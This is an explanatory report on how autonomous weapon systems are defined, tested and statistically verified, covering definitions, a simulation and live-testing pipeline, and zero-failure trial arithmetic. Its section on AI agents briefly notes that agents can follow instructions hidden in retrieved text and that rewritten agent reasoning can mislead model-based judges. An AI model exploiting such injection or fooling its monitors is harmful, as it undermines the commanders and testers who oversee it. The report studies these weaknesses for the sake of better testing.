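# Verifying autonomous weapon systems: test evidence and design standards that assume human oversight

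## What has to be shown before an autonomous weapon can be trusted?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by its operator. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots at incoming missiles and aircraft, is one example. It entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. Sari (2026) observes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that such systems have mostly been used against missiles and military aircraft in places with few civilians. Machine learning now lets designers build systems for a wider range of targets and places, where mistakes are easier to make and more likely to kill bystanders.

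The two grounds for trusting an autonomous weapon are measured performance and conformity to a design standard. To measure performance, testers run the weapon many times and count what happens. A design standard sets requirements for the weapon, its controls and its crew. Standards for autonomous weapons usually assume that a human will supervise the weapon, understand what it is doing and step in when it goes wrong. Policies contain both grounds, sometimes on the same page, and a reader can easily mistake one for the other.

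### Who picks the target

The most quoted definitions come from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can watch it and stop an engagement. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person has already chosen the target or a specific group of targets, and the machine only has to get the munition there.

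The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) uses "fire and forget" guided missiles as its standard example of a semi-autonomous weapon. A more recent example is the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it has a target and then dives into it). Operators flew the earlier versions by hand until the final dive, when the guidance took over and could follow the chosen target even after the radio link had failed.

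Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, finds and destroys radar transmitters. Its operators launch it against radars in general, and no one chooses the specific radar it attacks. Its manufacturer describes it as fully autonomous, according to the Congressional Research Service (2021), and Israel has exported it to countries including Chile and China.

The usual examples of operator-supervised weapons are the US Patriot and Aegis air defence systems, which both have an automatic mode for raids too large for human operators to handle. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes both as able to revert quickly to human control. Phalanx fits this category less clearly because it searches, detects, evaluates, tracks, fires and assesses the kill with no operator input during the engagement.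 A crew may be able to intervene, but the encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) states that a human's ability to monitor and react "pales in comparison to the machine".

These classes describe a way of using a weapon as much as the weapon itself. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the American company Anduril's Altius drones. They can recognise and track targets on their own, and Anduril has marketed them with an operator "on the loop", which would make them operator-supervised. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final call on each attack, which makes them semi-autonomous in practice. STM, the manufacturer of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, says a human operator performs its strikes from start to finish. But a 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the drone's use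 in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters with no data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous there, which STM disputes.

When a person confirms every attack in trials of an Altius drone, the results measure the drone and the person together, so they are poor evidence about the drone alone. A commander can drop the confirmation step much faster than anyone can repeat the trials without it.

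A weapon's classification can change in flight. A Just Security article describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks, spotted twenty minutes earlier. The swarm is semi-autonomous because the formation is a specific target group. By the time it arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether an operator has selected those targets, because the Pentagon has not specified how closely connected the members of such a group must be.

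### Why the definitions are still in dispute

States have argued over the definition of an autonomous weapon since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on especially harmful arms, and for most of that time in a group of governmental experts (GGE). In November 2024 the group provisionally settled on systems that can "identify and/or select, and engage" a target without human intervention (Congressional Research Service, 2025). By December 2025 the phrase had become "identify, select, and engage" in the group's working draft (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025). The group adopted a final report by consensus in September 2026.

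The UN and American definitions differ over whether to classify a weapon by what it can do or by what it is intended to do. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of that September session, the chair said that the characterisation depends on what a system is capable of, and that the group had considered and not adopted proposals based on its purpose. The American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon covers one that "is intended to only engage" what an operator has selected. An Altius that waits for its operator's consent as a matter of procedure therefore looks semi-autonomous under the American wording, but could well count as an autonomous weapon under the UN wording if it is able to do the whole job alone. The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a grouping that the attackers have determined, such as a particular formation, so a category within which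 the machine finds its own targets does not qualify. This explanation settles the Harpy's case more clearly than that of the scattered tanks.

The "loop" terms are used even less consistently. Just Security uses "on the loop" for operator-supervised weapons, while *Warfare* uses it for semi-autonomous ones. If a manufacturer says a human is on the loop, it could therefore mean that a person chose the target, or only that a person could have intervened.

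Definitions can also prejudge whether autonomous weapons can be trusted. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, contrast a "standard" view close to the Pentagon's with a "demanding" one, which reserves the word autonomous for much more sophisticated machines. Britain's Ministry of Defence adopted the demanding view in 2017. Its doctrine required an autonomous system to be capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction", and stated that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. No gun or radar-homing drone now in service would meet that description, so the statement ruled out none of them. The ministry softened the wording in 2022. Lundgren and Wood also object to definitions that require a weapon to go on learning in the field. Nobody could adequately test a system that rewrites its own program in combat, so such a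 definition makes autonomous weapons unverifiable from the start. The standard view has the opposite fault of being so broad that it includes landmines.

The most useful proposal for a tester is Sari's, which is to ask how the operator and the machine divide the work rather than whether the machine "selects". Typically the operator picks a category and a profile, and the machine finds the instances. Both steps can go wrong, so each needs its own evidence.

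The American directive is due to change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

### One engagement from start to finish

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States developed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), a small munition for finding mobile missile launchers. According to CNAS, it could fly up to 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles and destroy any object whose signature matched an entry in its library of approved targets. An attack by such a weapon would run roughly as follows.

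1. A commander chooses the category of target, the search area and the time limit. Engineers have already loaded the signatures. The errors at this stage are human ones, such as old intelligence, a search area that takes in a busy road, or a signature that also fits a civilian lorry.
2. The munition's sensors detect an object. Weather, jamming or a decoy can hide a real launcher or produce a false one.
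3. Software compares the object with the library and classifies it. A false match here leads to a wrongful engagement, meaning an attack that the operator did not intend or the law does not allow.
4. The munition selects one of the matches. It may have found a genuine launcher that is parked beside a clinic, and a library of launcher signatures contains nothing about clinics.
5. It steers to the target and detonates. Guidance can fail, or the target can move.
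6. If there is a supervisor, that person can call off the attack at any point before impact. This takes a working link, an accurate display and someone who notices in time.
7. Someone assesses the result. If the records are poor, a mistake at any earlier step may go unnoticed and happen again.

NATO's procedure for targets that appear at short notice has a similar order. Crews working from an approved target list must also obtain positive identification before they fire, which means determining that the object in front of them is the approved target. An autonomous weapon takes over that last check, or a crude version of it. Lawyers disagree about whether the operator must therefore finish verifying the target before launch. The International Committee of the Red Cross suggests so, but Sari argues that this is impossible, because there is no definite object to verify until the machine has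 found one.

The 2012 version of the American directive listed the causes of failure it was meant to guard against. The list, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) published at the time, includes human error, breakdowns between operator and machine, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors and enemy cyber attack. Several of these arise outside the munition, so testing the munition alone will not reveal them.

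Giving more of the steps back to people does not remove the errors. CNAS cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan which found that misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces, and that human operators made most of those misidentifications. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. CNAS attributes this to the cognitive overload of commanders who faced aircraft and gunboats at once, and suggests that better automation might have prevented it. That is possible, but CNAS offers no test evidence for it.

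### Four claims that need separate evidence

"The weapon is reliable" can mean at least four things.

Trusting an autonomous weapon can mean trusting that it hits what it selects. Engineers have long measured this, commonly as circular error probable, the radius of a circle around the aimpoint within which half of all shots fall. For American bombs dropped on Germany in the Second World War, it was 3,300 feet. CNAS says modern guided weapons miss by tens of feet or less on average, whatever the range. This is the easiest of the four claims to test, since a tester can fire at a known target and measure how far from it the shot lands.

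Trusting an autonomous weapon can also mean trusting it to select only the targets it should. An accurate weapon with a bad classifier will still hit the wrong object. Developers would have to show that the weapon won't wrongly attack any lorry, bus or tractor it might meet, and no test range holds all of them. LOCAAS was tested successfully, but the Pentagon's leaders never fielded it, because they judged the risk of unintended attacks too high, especially as the search area or the length of the mission grew.

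Another claim to be shown is that the weapon stops when told to. This depends partly on the machine and partly on the people and radios around it. A data link would have let operators check on LOCAAS in flight, but it would have added cost and given an enemy something new to attack. Without a link, a limit set in advance, such as a timer or a boundary, has to stop the weapon. A tester can check the timer, but that does not show whether an operator would have given the order in time.

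Finally, there must be evidence that someone can be held to account after the weapon is used. Firing trials cannot establish this, because it depends on records, a chain of command and whether the people in that chain understood what they were switching on. The UN group's draft states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", but that statement does not settle which person is responsible.

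A weapon can pass on any one of these and fail on the others.

### What the testing words mean

Verification is checking that a system meets its specification, and validation is checking that it does what its users need. Suppose the specification for a munition that hunts launchers is "attack only objects that match the library". The munition passes verification if it never attacks anything outside the library. But if the library entry for a launcher also fits a fuel tanker, the munition will attack tankers while still meeting its specification, and only validation would reveal the problem. An autonomous weapon can meet its specification and still fall far short of what its users need, because nobody has managed to write "select only what the law allows" as a target signature.

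Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building the weapon, to find and fix faults. Operational testing comes later, before fielding, when typical users rather than engineers operate the weapon in conditions as realistic as testers can arrange. A good result in developmental testing shows that the design can work, often with its designers present, but it is weaker evidence that the weapon will work for a tired crew under attack.

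All of these results hold within an operating envelope, the stated range of places, weather, targets, enemy actions and communications in which the weapon is meant to work. The American CAPTOR mine of 1979 had a very favourable envelope. It was anchored in deep water, where its sonar ignored surface ships and it released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. Once in place, it needed no human. CNAS rates its risk of unintended attack as extremely low, because there were no civilian objects at that depth and friendly submarines would know where the minefields were. Much of that safety came from the envelope. If an allied navy had not known where the minefields were, the same mine would have endangered its submarines.

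### Measurements and conditional claims

A test result measures how a weapon performs under the conditions tested. Suppose testers fly a munition 200 times over open desert in clear weather and it attacks the wrong object twice. Using that result to predict how often it would do so over a town in the rain requires a further argument, which may be unsound.

A design standard supports a conditional claim that the weapon is safe if the operator does X, such as watching a display, understanding it and pressing a button within a few seconds. The claim can be true and still be worthless in use, because the link is down or the operator has six other displays to watch. Unlike a measurement, which misleads when conditions change, a conditional claim misleads when its condition is false. More testing of the machine will not help in that case, because the doubt is about whether the operator can do X.

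In practice, policies combine requirements for testing with requirements for human oversight. The Pentagon requires "extensive testing, reviews and management oversight" before it approves any weapon, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), and it also requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. Under the UN group's draft of December 2025, states should likewise test and evaluate these weapons, with realistic simulations of their use, and ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". They should also limit the area and duration of an operation, make sure that someone or something can deactivate the weapon in time, train the operators, and guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The draft gives no figure for how much testing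 is enough or how quickly the weapon must be deactivated.

None of this is binding yet. In November 2026 the treaty's member states failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules, with the United States and Russia among those opposed, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The expert group will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, but the states have postponed deciding its legal form. Signatories also differ on what human judgement and control mean. At the September session, Türkiye accepted the text on the understanding that its references to them create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

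## How are autonomous weapons tested?

Testers cannot both cover every situation a weapon might meet and make every test realistic. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), testers can examine a great many situations only by simplifying them, while the most accurate tests are slow, expensive and few. The guidebook therefore advises alternating between the two. Testers run large batches of cheap, simplified tests to find where the weapon performs poorly, then run the more accurate tests under those conditions. If the results differ, the simplified model usually contains a mistake, so testers correct it, rerun the batch and move on to a larger part of the weapon or a wider range of conditions.

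The Department of Defense wrote the guidebook as a non-binding manual for test teams and does not claim that its methods guarantee success. A hypothetical loitering munition will illustrate how the sequence works. It flies to an area ten kilometres square, searches it for half an hour with a daylight camera and an infrared sensor, and dives on any armoured vehicle it recognises. Its operator can call off an attack as long as the data link holds.

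### From a mission to a requirement

Engineers can't test the munition against a requirement like "attack armoured vehicles and avoid civilian ones", because it doesn't specify whether an armoured ambulance counts as a target, or a tank that its crew has abandoned. According to the Department of Defense, engineers can usually write workable requirements for hardware, power and radios, but often not for autonomous behaviour. It gives the example of a robot arm that has to pick up a tool without hitting anything. Engineers who don't specialise in autonomy may write detailed rules that conflict ("the arm shall not contact objects" and "the arm shall grasp the tool"), or rely on a list of objects to avoid that can never be complete. Or they may delete every requirement about behaviour as untestable, which leaves the designer with very little guidance.

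A usable requirement specifies which decision the machine has to make, what information it needs, how to score the decision and when the requirement applies. For example, a requirement for the munition might be that, in visibility above two kilometres, it dives only on the eight vehicle types in its library and breaks off if its sensors detect a person or any other vehicle within 50 metres of the target. Testers can score every part of this requirement, but it doesn't cover crews who are surrendering, and it may not protect ambulances built on the same chassis as troop carriers.

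This stage requires little except experts' time. The Department of Defense wants test staff to take part from the beginning, and admits that on traditional programmes they have often had very little to do with writing requirements.

### Counting the situations

Testers next list the factors that might change the munition's behaviour. Even a few factors, each with a few settings, produce a large number of combinations.

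| Factor | Settings | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | clear, rain, fog, snow, blowing dust | 5 |
| Clutter | desert, farmland, woodland, village, town | 5 |
| Decoys | none, inflatable, heated, burnt-out wreck | 4 |
| Jamming | none, satellite navigation, data link, both | 4 |
| Civilian vehicles nearby | none, cars, lorries, buses, tractors, excavators | 6 |
| All combinations | 5 × 5 × 4 × 4 × 6 | 2,400 |

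Flying 2,400 combinations of test conditions once each would take 240 days at ten flights a day. Adding three levels of light, eight directions of approach and five states of the target (moving, dug in, camouflaged and so on) would raise the total to 288,000 combinations and the time to almost 79 years. Twelve more factors with only two settings each would bring the total above a billion. The Department of Defense thinks an autonomous system could easily face billions to trillions of combinations.

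Designed experiments are the standard way to learn more from fewer runs. Testers vary all the factors together, using a plan that lets them separate the effects afterwards. For the factors in the table, 30 well-chosen flights can cover every pair of settings, such as fog with tractors, or a heated decoy with a jammed data link. But those flights cover at most 30 of the 150 combinations of weather, clutter and civilian vehicle. If the munition mistakes a tractor for a tank only in fog and only in a village, testers will probably miss the error.

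The Department of Defense considers scientific test design useful for every autonomous system, and its regulations require it. However, *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a report from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that runs US government research centres, argues that designed experiments cannot guarantee adequate coverage of a complex autonomous system. A small change in what its sensors receive can produce a large change in what it does, so good results at two test points don't ensure a good result between them. Random sampling doesn't solve the problem either, because nobody knows how often each situation will occur in a war, and an enemy will try to bring about the ones the system handles badly. Designed tests are still worth running even though their results aren't a guarantee, because thirty flights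 planned to cover different conditions reveal more than thirty flights in fine weather.

### Testing the perception model on images

The munition recognises vehicles with a machine-learning model, which engineers train on labelled images instead of writing the rules by hand. They split the images into three sets: one to train the model, one to adjust its settings, and a third, used for neither, to test it. The test measures how often the model finds armoured vehicles and how often it flags something else by mistake. Repeating the test takes little time or money. Most of the expense is in collecting and labelling the images, which requires people who can tell one vehicle from another.

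Suppose the test set shows 1,000 armoured vehicles and 9,000 civilian ones, and the model flags 950 of the armoured vehicles and 45 of the civilian ones. About 95% of its alerts are correct. The army then sends the munition over a district with 10 armoured vehicles and 10,000 civilian ones. At the same error rates, the model would flag nine or ten armoured vehicles and about 50 civilian ones, so roughly five in every six alerts would be wrong. The share of correct alerts falls because the test set had a far higher proportion of armoured vehicles than the district does.

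Good images are also hard to get. As the Department of Defense points out, hostile states hide their plans and tactics and deliberately mislead observers, so there are no reliable data on how their forces will behave in a war. Manufacturers may also refuse to share important data they consider proprietary. Government testers then can't check for themselves what the model was trained on, or whether the training set included some of the supposedly held-out images.

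It is also difficult to tell which features the model relies on. The Department of Defense gives the example of a self-driving car that seems to recognise stop signs but reacts to a certain shade of red. The munition's model might rely on caterpillar tracks, which excavators also have. If the test set contains no excavators, the score will not reveal the mistake. An image test also does not show whether the rest of the munition uses the model's output correctly, for instance by breaking off the attack when a lorry drives up.

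### Simulating the search

To test more than the perception model, engineers connect the munition's software to a simulated munition in a simulated landscape. They can run the simulation faster than real time, and the Department of Defense suggests that powerful computers can cover trillions of scenarios this way. A program can automatically vary the light, terrain and sensor noise, which produces situations that a human planner might not think of. The largest costs come early, when engineers build the models and the government negotiates access to the manufacturer's software.

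Boundary searches make better use of simulated runs by concentrating them where performance changes fastest. Suppose a munition recognises tanks almost every time in visibility above 1,500 metres and almost never below 500. Testers would learn little from more runs at either extreme, so the search program concentrates on the range between them and might find that recognition drops sharply between 900 and 800 metres. Testers would then make some of their live flights in those conditions. Similar programs look for isolated failures, such as a single sun angle at which the model mistakes barns for tanks.

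In adversarial testing, people or programs play the enemy and look for conditions that make the weapon fail. They might find a paint pattern that makes the model classify a tractor as a tank, or send a false navigation signal that shifts the search area over a town. This is useful for finding weaknesses but poor for estimating how often the weapon will fail, because testers look for the worst cases. They also have to guess the enemy's methods and may miss some. Repeated attacks on real hardware add to its wear, and testers may need spare munitions.

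These results are unreliable if the simulator is wrong. Pentagon policy requires staff to validate every simulation that supports a decision and to accredit it for a specific use. Validation means comparing the simulation with live results, and the Department of Defense advises testers to compare the spread as well as the average. For example, a simulated munition might recognise tanks at an average of 1,000 metres, and nearly always between 900 and 1,100. If live flights also average 1,000 metres but range from 300 to 1,700, the simulator is badly wrong even though the averages agree. It leaves out the late recognitions, which give the munition little time to check for bystanders. Running a simulation faster or slower than real time can also introduce errors, because some control software only behaves realistically in real time.

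Testers can validate a simulator only by comparing it with real flights, but they need it most for conditions in which they can't fly, such as a crowded town under attack. For those conditions, they have to assume that the simulator is accurate.

### Bringing in real hardware

Testers then replace the simulated parts with real ones. An inexpensive early step is to run the software on the munition's own processor with simulated camera images to check the timing. If the processor takes 1.5 seconds to classify an object and the munition flies at 40 metres a second, it travels 60 metres between taking a picture and reacting to it.

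Live, virtual and constructive testing mixes real equipment (live), simulated equipment with real people at the controls (virtual) and simulated equipment with simulated people (constructive). For example, a real munition could fly over an empty range while a computer feeds its sensors a simulated column of tanks with a bus in the middle. Testers could then find out, without endangering anyone, whether the munition would attack the bus. But if the simulated tanks are easier to recognise than real ones, the results will overstate the munition's performance. The Department of Defense warns that the simulators are expensive and that connecting them to live equipment requires specialists.

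When the real weapon doesn't exist yet or costs too much to crash, engineers can test its autonomy software in another aircraft, called a surrogate platform. The Department of Defense describes a progression from a foam hobby plane to small drones and then to modified fighters such as the X-62A. For the munition, a small reusable drone could fly the same search dozens of times and land after each one. This would test how the software searches for and selects targets, but not how the real airframe dives or whether its vibration blurs the camera. A small surrogate may also have no room for the full computer.

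Before live flights, a team may carry out a hazard analysis called System-Theoretic Process Analysis. The team draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, then considers four ways each command could lead to harm. The command might not be given when it's needed, be given when it shouldn't be, come at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop too soon or go on too long. For the munition's abort command, the team would ask what happens if the command arrives halfway through a dive.

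The Department of Defense reports the results of one such analysis, a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas of an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the compulsory airworthiness and safety processes, but the team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the flight test procedures. The protection that should have kept the aircraft within safe limits was inadequate. The procedure for handing control between the human and the software was sometimes ambiguous, and the manoeuvre for returning control to the human was possibly unsafe. The count depends on the analysts' judgement, and the method doesn't produce probabilities, so it is unknown how many of the issues would have caused an accident. But the study is good evidence that the compulsory checks had missed many safety problems.

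In live developmental trials, the complete munition flies over a closed range where the test team chooses and positions the vehicles. The team can measure whether the munition finds the tank, ignores the tractor and breaks off its attack when someone drives a remote-controlled lorry within 50 metres. Each completed attack destroys a munition and probably a target. Because the range has to be clear of people, testers can't try the weapon in real traffic, and the planned layout is much more orderly than a battlefield.

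### Finding out why it failed

If the munition dives on a tractor during a live trial, engineers can't determine from the impact alone what to repair. The camera may have been faulty, or the model may have classified the tractor as a tank. The software may also have classified the tractor and a tank correctly but confused their positions, or all its information may have been correct and a badly written rule caused the attack.

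Cognitive instrumentation is equipment and software that records what the system perceived, what it inferred and why it acted. Sparrow and colleagues consider it essential for complex autonomous systems. They argue that no test programme can cover every situation, so mission results alone can't establish that a system's decisions are dependable, and evaluators must also examine how the system reaches them. If the log read "tank, 91% confidence" at the tractor's position, the engineers would know to re-examine the training images. Logs can also expose false successes. The munition might lose the tank it had selected and accidentally hit the one next to it, which an observer on the ground would score as a hit.

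Sparrow and colleagues illustrate the problem with accidents on public roads. In two separate incidents, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a stationary fire engine at 60 miles an hour. A self-driving car being tested by Uber killed a pedestrian crossing the road at night, although a safety driver was on board to prevent such accidents. Official investigations were unfinished when the report came out, so Sparrow and colleagues could only list possible causes: a hardware failure, a software defect or a deliberate design choice. The Uber death is a well-documented failure during a trial, and the human safeguard failed along with the machine. An observer with an abort switch on a weapons range is the same kind of safeguard as the safety driver.

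Instrumentation needs space, weight and power, which are scarce on a small munition, and engineers have to design it in from the start. It can also produce more data than analysts can handle. Recording what a neural network detected is much easier than explaining why, and the Department of Defense concedes that the record may not make an AI component understandable. The department adds that resources for this kind of instrumentation are currently lacking.

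### Trials with ordinary users

For operational testing, a unit takes the munition on an exercise, with other units around it and someone playing the enemy. Testers can now measure what the crew and the munition achieve together, including how well the crew chooses search areas and how quickly it notices a mistake. This is the most realistic stage before fielding, but it covers the fewest situations because exercises tie up troops, equipment and ranges and take a long time to organise. The organisers still can't reproduce everything an enemy might do, or the fear of being killed.

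The Department of Defense recommends different tests for different human roles. If an operator has to approve every attack, testers should focus on whether the display helps that person make an informed decision. If the operator only supervises, testers should check that the system detects anomalies and raises the alarm, and that people respond effectively. When the munition is out of contact, they should check that it stays within its commander's instructions.

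Testing should also continue after the weapon enters service, because many of the most serious failures are too rare to turn up in trials and because crews find new uses for their weapons. Engineers designed the American GBU-12 laser-guided bomb for stationary targets such as buildings, but aircrews later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. If soldiers began to use the munition against boats, its test record would be of little help in predicting the results.

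Rare failures are more worrying when an army owns many copies of the same machine. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly all at once. A decoy that fools one of the munitions will probably fool the other 500.

### When the system contains AI agents

The munition's perception model does one job, whereas general-purpose models can do many. Developers increasingly use these models as agents, which pursue a goal over many steps, choose their own sources, operate other software, keep a memory and delegate tasks to other agents. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

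*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines whether existing test methods are good enough to keep such promises. It identifies eight assumptions behind 240 test practices drawn from 26 documents, with a focus on American, British and NATO practice, and argues that AI agents weaken all eight. One assumption is that a human supervisor can keep the system in check, which the paper discusses but does not assess in detail. The other seven concern the system itself.

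Their subject is how forces are directed rather than the weapons themselves, but an agent could easily end up deciding where a weapon goes. Suppose a planning agent reads the intelligence reports each morning and proposes the munition's search area. The munition's trial results would then be less informative, because people chose the search areas in the trials.

Testing the agent would be harder than testing the munition. Testers usually group similar cases and try one from each group. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that proposes moving a maintenance unit, and also moving the unit that protects the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Both proposals reassign a unit, so a tester might group them together and sample only the harmless one. Similarly, two search areas of equal size might look equivalent even though one contains a road full of refugees.

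If testers cut off one sensor to measure the effect, an agent may interfere with the experiment by turning to other sources, which changes several things at once. The agent may also retrieve text that its model treats as an instruction, which gives an enemy a way to influence it.

Repeating a test is less informative too, because each step depends on the one before and small differences grow. If an agent had a 99% chance of getting each step right, and the steps were independent, it would complete a 50-step task without a mistake only about 60% of the time. In reality, an early mistake can affect every later step, so testers can't calculate the reliability of a full run from the reliability of each step and have to measure complete runs. Richard and colleagues point out that two staffs could give the same planning system the same problem and receive different plans, even if neither staff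 made an error.

Unlike an ordinary weapon, an agent with memory may behave differently a few months after passing its tests, even if nobody has changed its software. Test organisations usually repeat their tests after a declared change, but nobody declares a change in what an agent remembers. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also calls for monitoring of changes to the design or the operating environment, but an agent's memories don't fit clearly into either category. An agent can also change its priorities, and observers may be unable to tell whether it is responding sensibly to new intelligence or has misunderstood the commander's intent.

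Groups of agents can fail even when every member does its job. In another of the paper's examples, separate agents plan supplies, strikes and reconnaissance. Each plan is sound, but the plans are based on different positions for the same forces, and the contradiction appears only when someone combines them. Testing the whole group could expose such failures, but the results vary so much that real effects are hard to detect. Richard and colleagues cite research on ten recent designs for coordinating agents. For seven of them, the reported effects were smaller than the normal variation between runs.

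One recommended approach is for testers to make narrower claims. They probably can't show that a planning agent is safe in general. They may be able to show that, in an advisory role and a stated region, it can't submit a search area outside a fixed boundary, because a separate program checks each proposal and blocks any that fall outside. Under this approach, testers would also examine every step leading to a proposal, since an acceptable search area might be based on a forged report, and measure how much the results vary between runs. Test results would have expiry conditions and a named owner, because some evidence will only be available once the system is in service.

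Because examining thousands of paths by hand is slow, developers have begun to use other language models as judges. In the first benchmark to compare such judges with expert assessments, none did well on every type of task. In another study, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues, who review both studies, conclude that model-based judges are better suited to exploring and sorting results than to certifying a system.

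There is less evidence for all this than for the older methods. Richard and colleagues ran no tests themselves and mostly inferred the problems from the properties of agents and the descriptions of test methods. Classified programmes may already have dealt with some of these problems. But the companies that build the underlying models have not mastered evaluation either. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed failures in their own evaluation programmes in July 2026.

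## How much can a given number of tests prove?

The people who decide on a weapon usually see its trial results as a count, such as 20 live shots and no wrongful engagements. Statisticians can convert that count into an upper limit on the failure rate. The limit is often much higher than a clean record suggests, and it holds only if the trials resemble combat.

### What a clean record rules out

If a weapon fails each trial with probability p, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A weapon that fails 1% of the time would pass 100 trials in a row 37% of the time, so 100 clean trials are weak evidence that a weapon's failure rate is below 1%. It would pass 299 in a row just under 5% of the time, so when a weapon passes 299 trials without a failure, testers say they have shown with 95% confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time.

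Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 1 minus the confidence level and solving for n gives the number of failure-free trials they need:

n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. At 95% confidence, n is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate, so demonstrating a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials.

| Failure rate ruled out at 95% confidence | Failure-free trials | Time at ten trials a day |
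|---|---|---|
| 14% | 20 | 2 days |
| 1% | 299 | 30 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10 months |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 8 years |
| 0.0001% | about 3 million | 820 years |

Twenty clean live shots therefore show only that the failure rate is below about 14%. At that rate, about 70 of 500 munitions would fail.

If a test is meant to show that a weapon fails less than 1% of the time, 95% confidence means that a weapon failing 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing. If manufacturers submitted 20 such weapons, on average one would pass. A weapon that passes does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being good enough.

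The test can also reject good weapons. A weapon that fails once in 1,000 trials, a tenth of the permitted rate, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. Allowing one failure cuts the risk of rejecting that weapon to about 8%, but testers then need 473 trials to support the same claim. Allowing two failures requires 628. Testers have to choose the number of allowed failures in advance. If they plan 299 trials but continue to 473 when they see one failure, the chance of passing a weapon that fails 1% of the time rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

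The munition from the first section attacked the wrong object twice in 200 desert flights, an observed failure rate of 1%. At the same level of confidence, its true failure rate could be as high as 3.1%.

A trial counts only if it gave the weapon a chance to fail. Suppose a weapon attacks no civilian vehicles in 299 test flights, but only 40 of those flights had a civilian vehicle in the area. The testers have 40 relevant trials, which rule out a failure rate above 7.2% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take 299 relevant trials without a failure.

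### When valid targets are rare

Even a low error rate per object produces many wrong selections when valid targets are rare, as with the munition searching a district of 10,000 civilian vehicles. In a less extreme case, a munition examines 10,000 objects, of which 200 (2%) are valid targets. It correctly selects 190 of the valid targets (95%) and wrongly selects 98 of the other 9,800 objects (1%), so about 34% of its 288 selections are wrong.

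The manufacturer could truthfully advertise 98.9% accuracy. Accuracy is the share of all classifications that are correct, and most of this munition's classifications are correct rejections of non-targets. A munition that never selected anything would be 98% accurate. The Department of Defense guidebook also defines precision, the share of selections that are correct, and recall, the share of real targets that the model identifies. This munition has 95% recall but only 66% precision.

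If half the objects in an area were valid targets, only about 1% of the objects the same munition selected would be invalid targets. A precision figure from a test range is therefore almost meaningless unless the testers also report what share of the objects on the range were valid targets.

In the original example, for fewer than 1% of selections to be wrong, the munition could mistake no more than about one in 5,100 non-targets for a target. By the zero-failure formula, testers would have to show it about 15,300 non-targets without it making a single mistake. They could do this with images, but hardly with real lorries and tractors on a range.

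### How the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that trials are independent. But testers may repeat flights against the same vehicle layout, because moving the vehicles takes longer than launching another drone. If they test 30 layouts ten times each, and the layout determines the result, they have only 30 independent trials. A record with no failures then puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 9.5%, compared with 1% for 300 independent trials. Thousands of frames from one video are not independent trials either.

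Engineers could try to reduce the testing needed by fitting two classifiers and requiring both to agree, but they can't assume that the classifiers' errors are independent. If each wrongly accepts 1% of non-targets, independence would mean that both are wrong together only once in 10,000 times. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why this is too optimistic. Some inputs are harder than others, so an input that defeats one program is more likely to defeat the other. Suppose each classifier is wrong half the time in the most confusing 2% of scenes and never wrong elsewhere. Each has an error rate of 1%, but even if their errors are independent within those confusing scenes, both are wrong in 0.5% of all scenes, 50 times the rate calculated by assuming independence throughout. Experiments that Littlewood and Strigini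 cite found that separately written versions of a program did improve reliability, though by much less than independence would imply.

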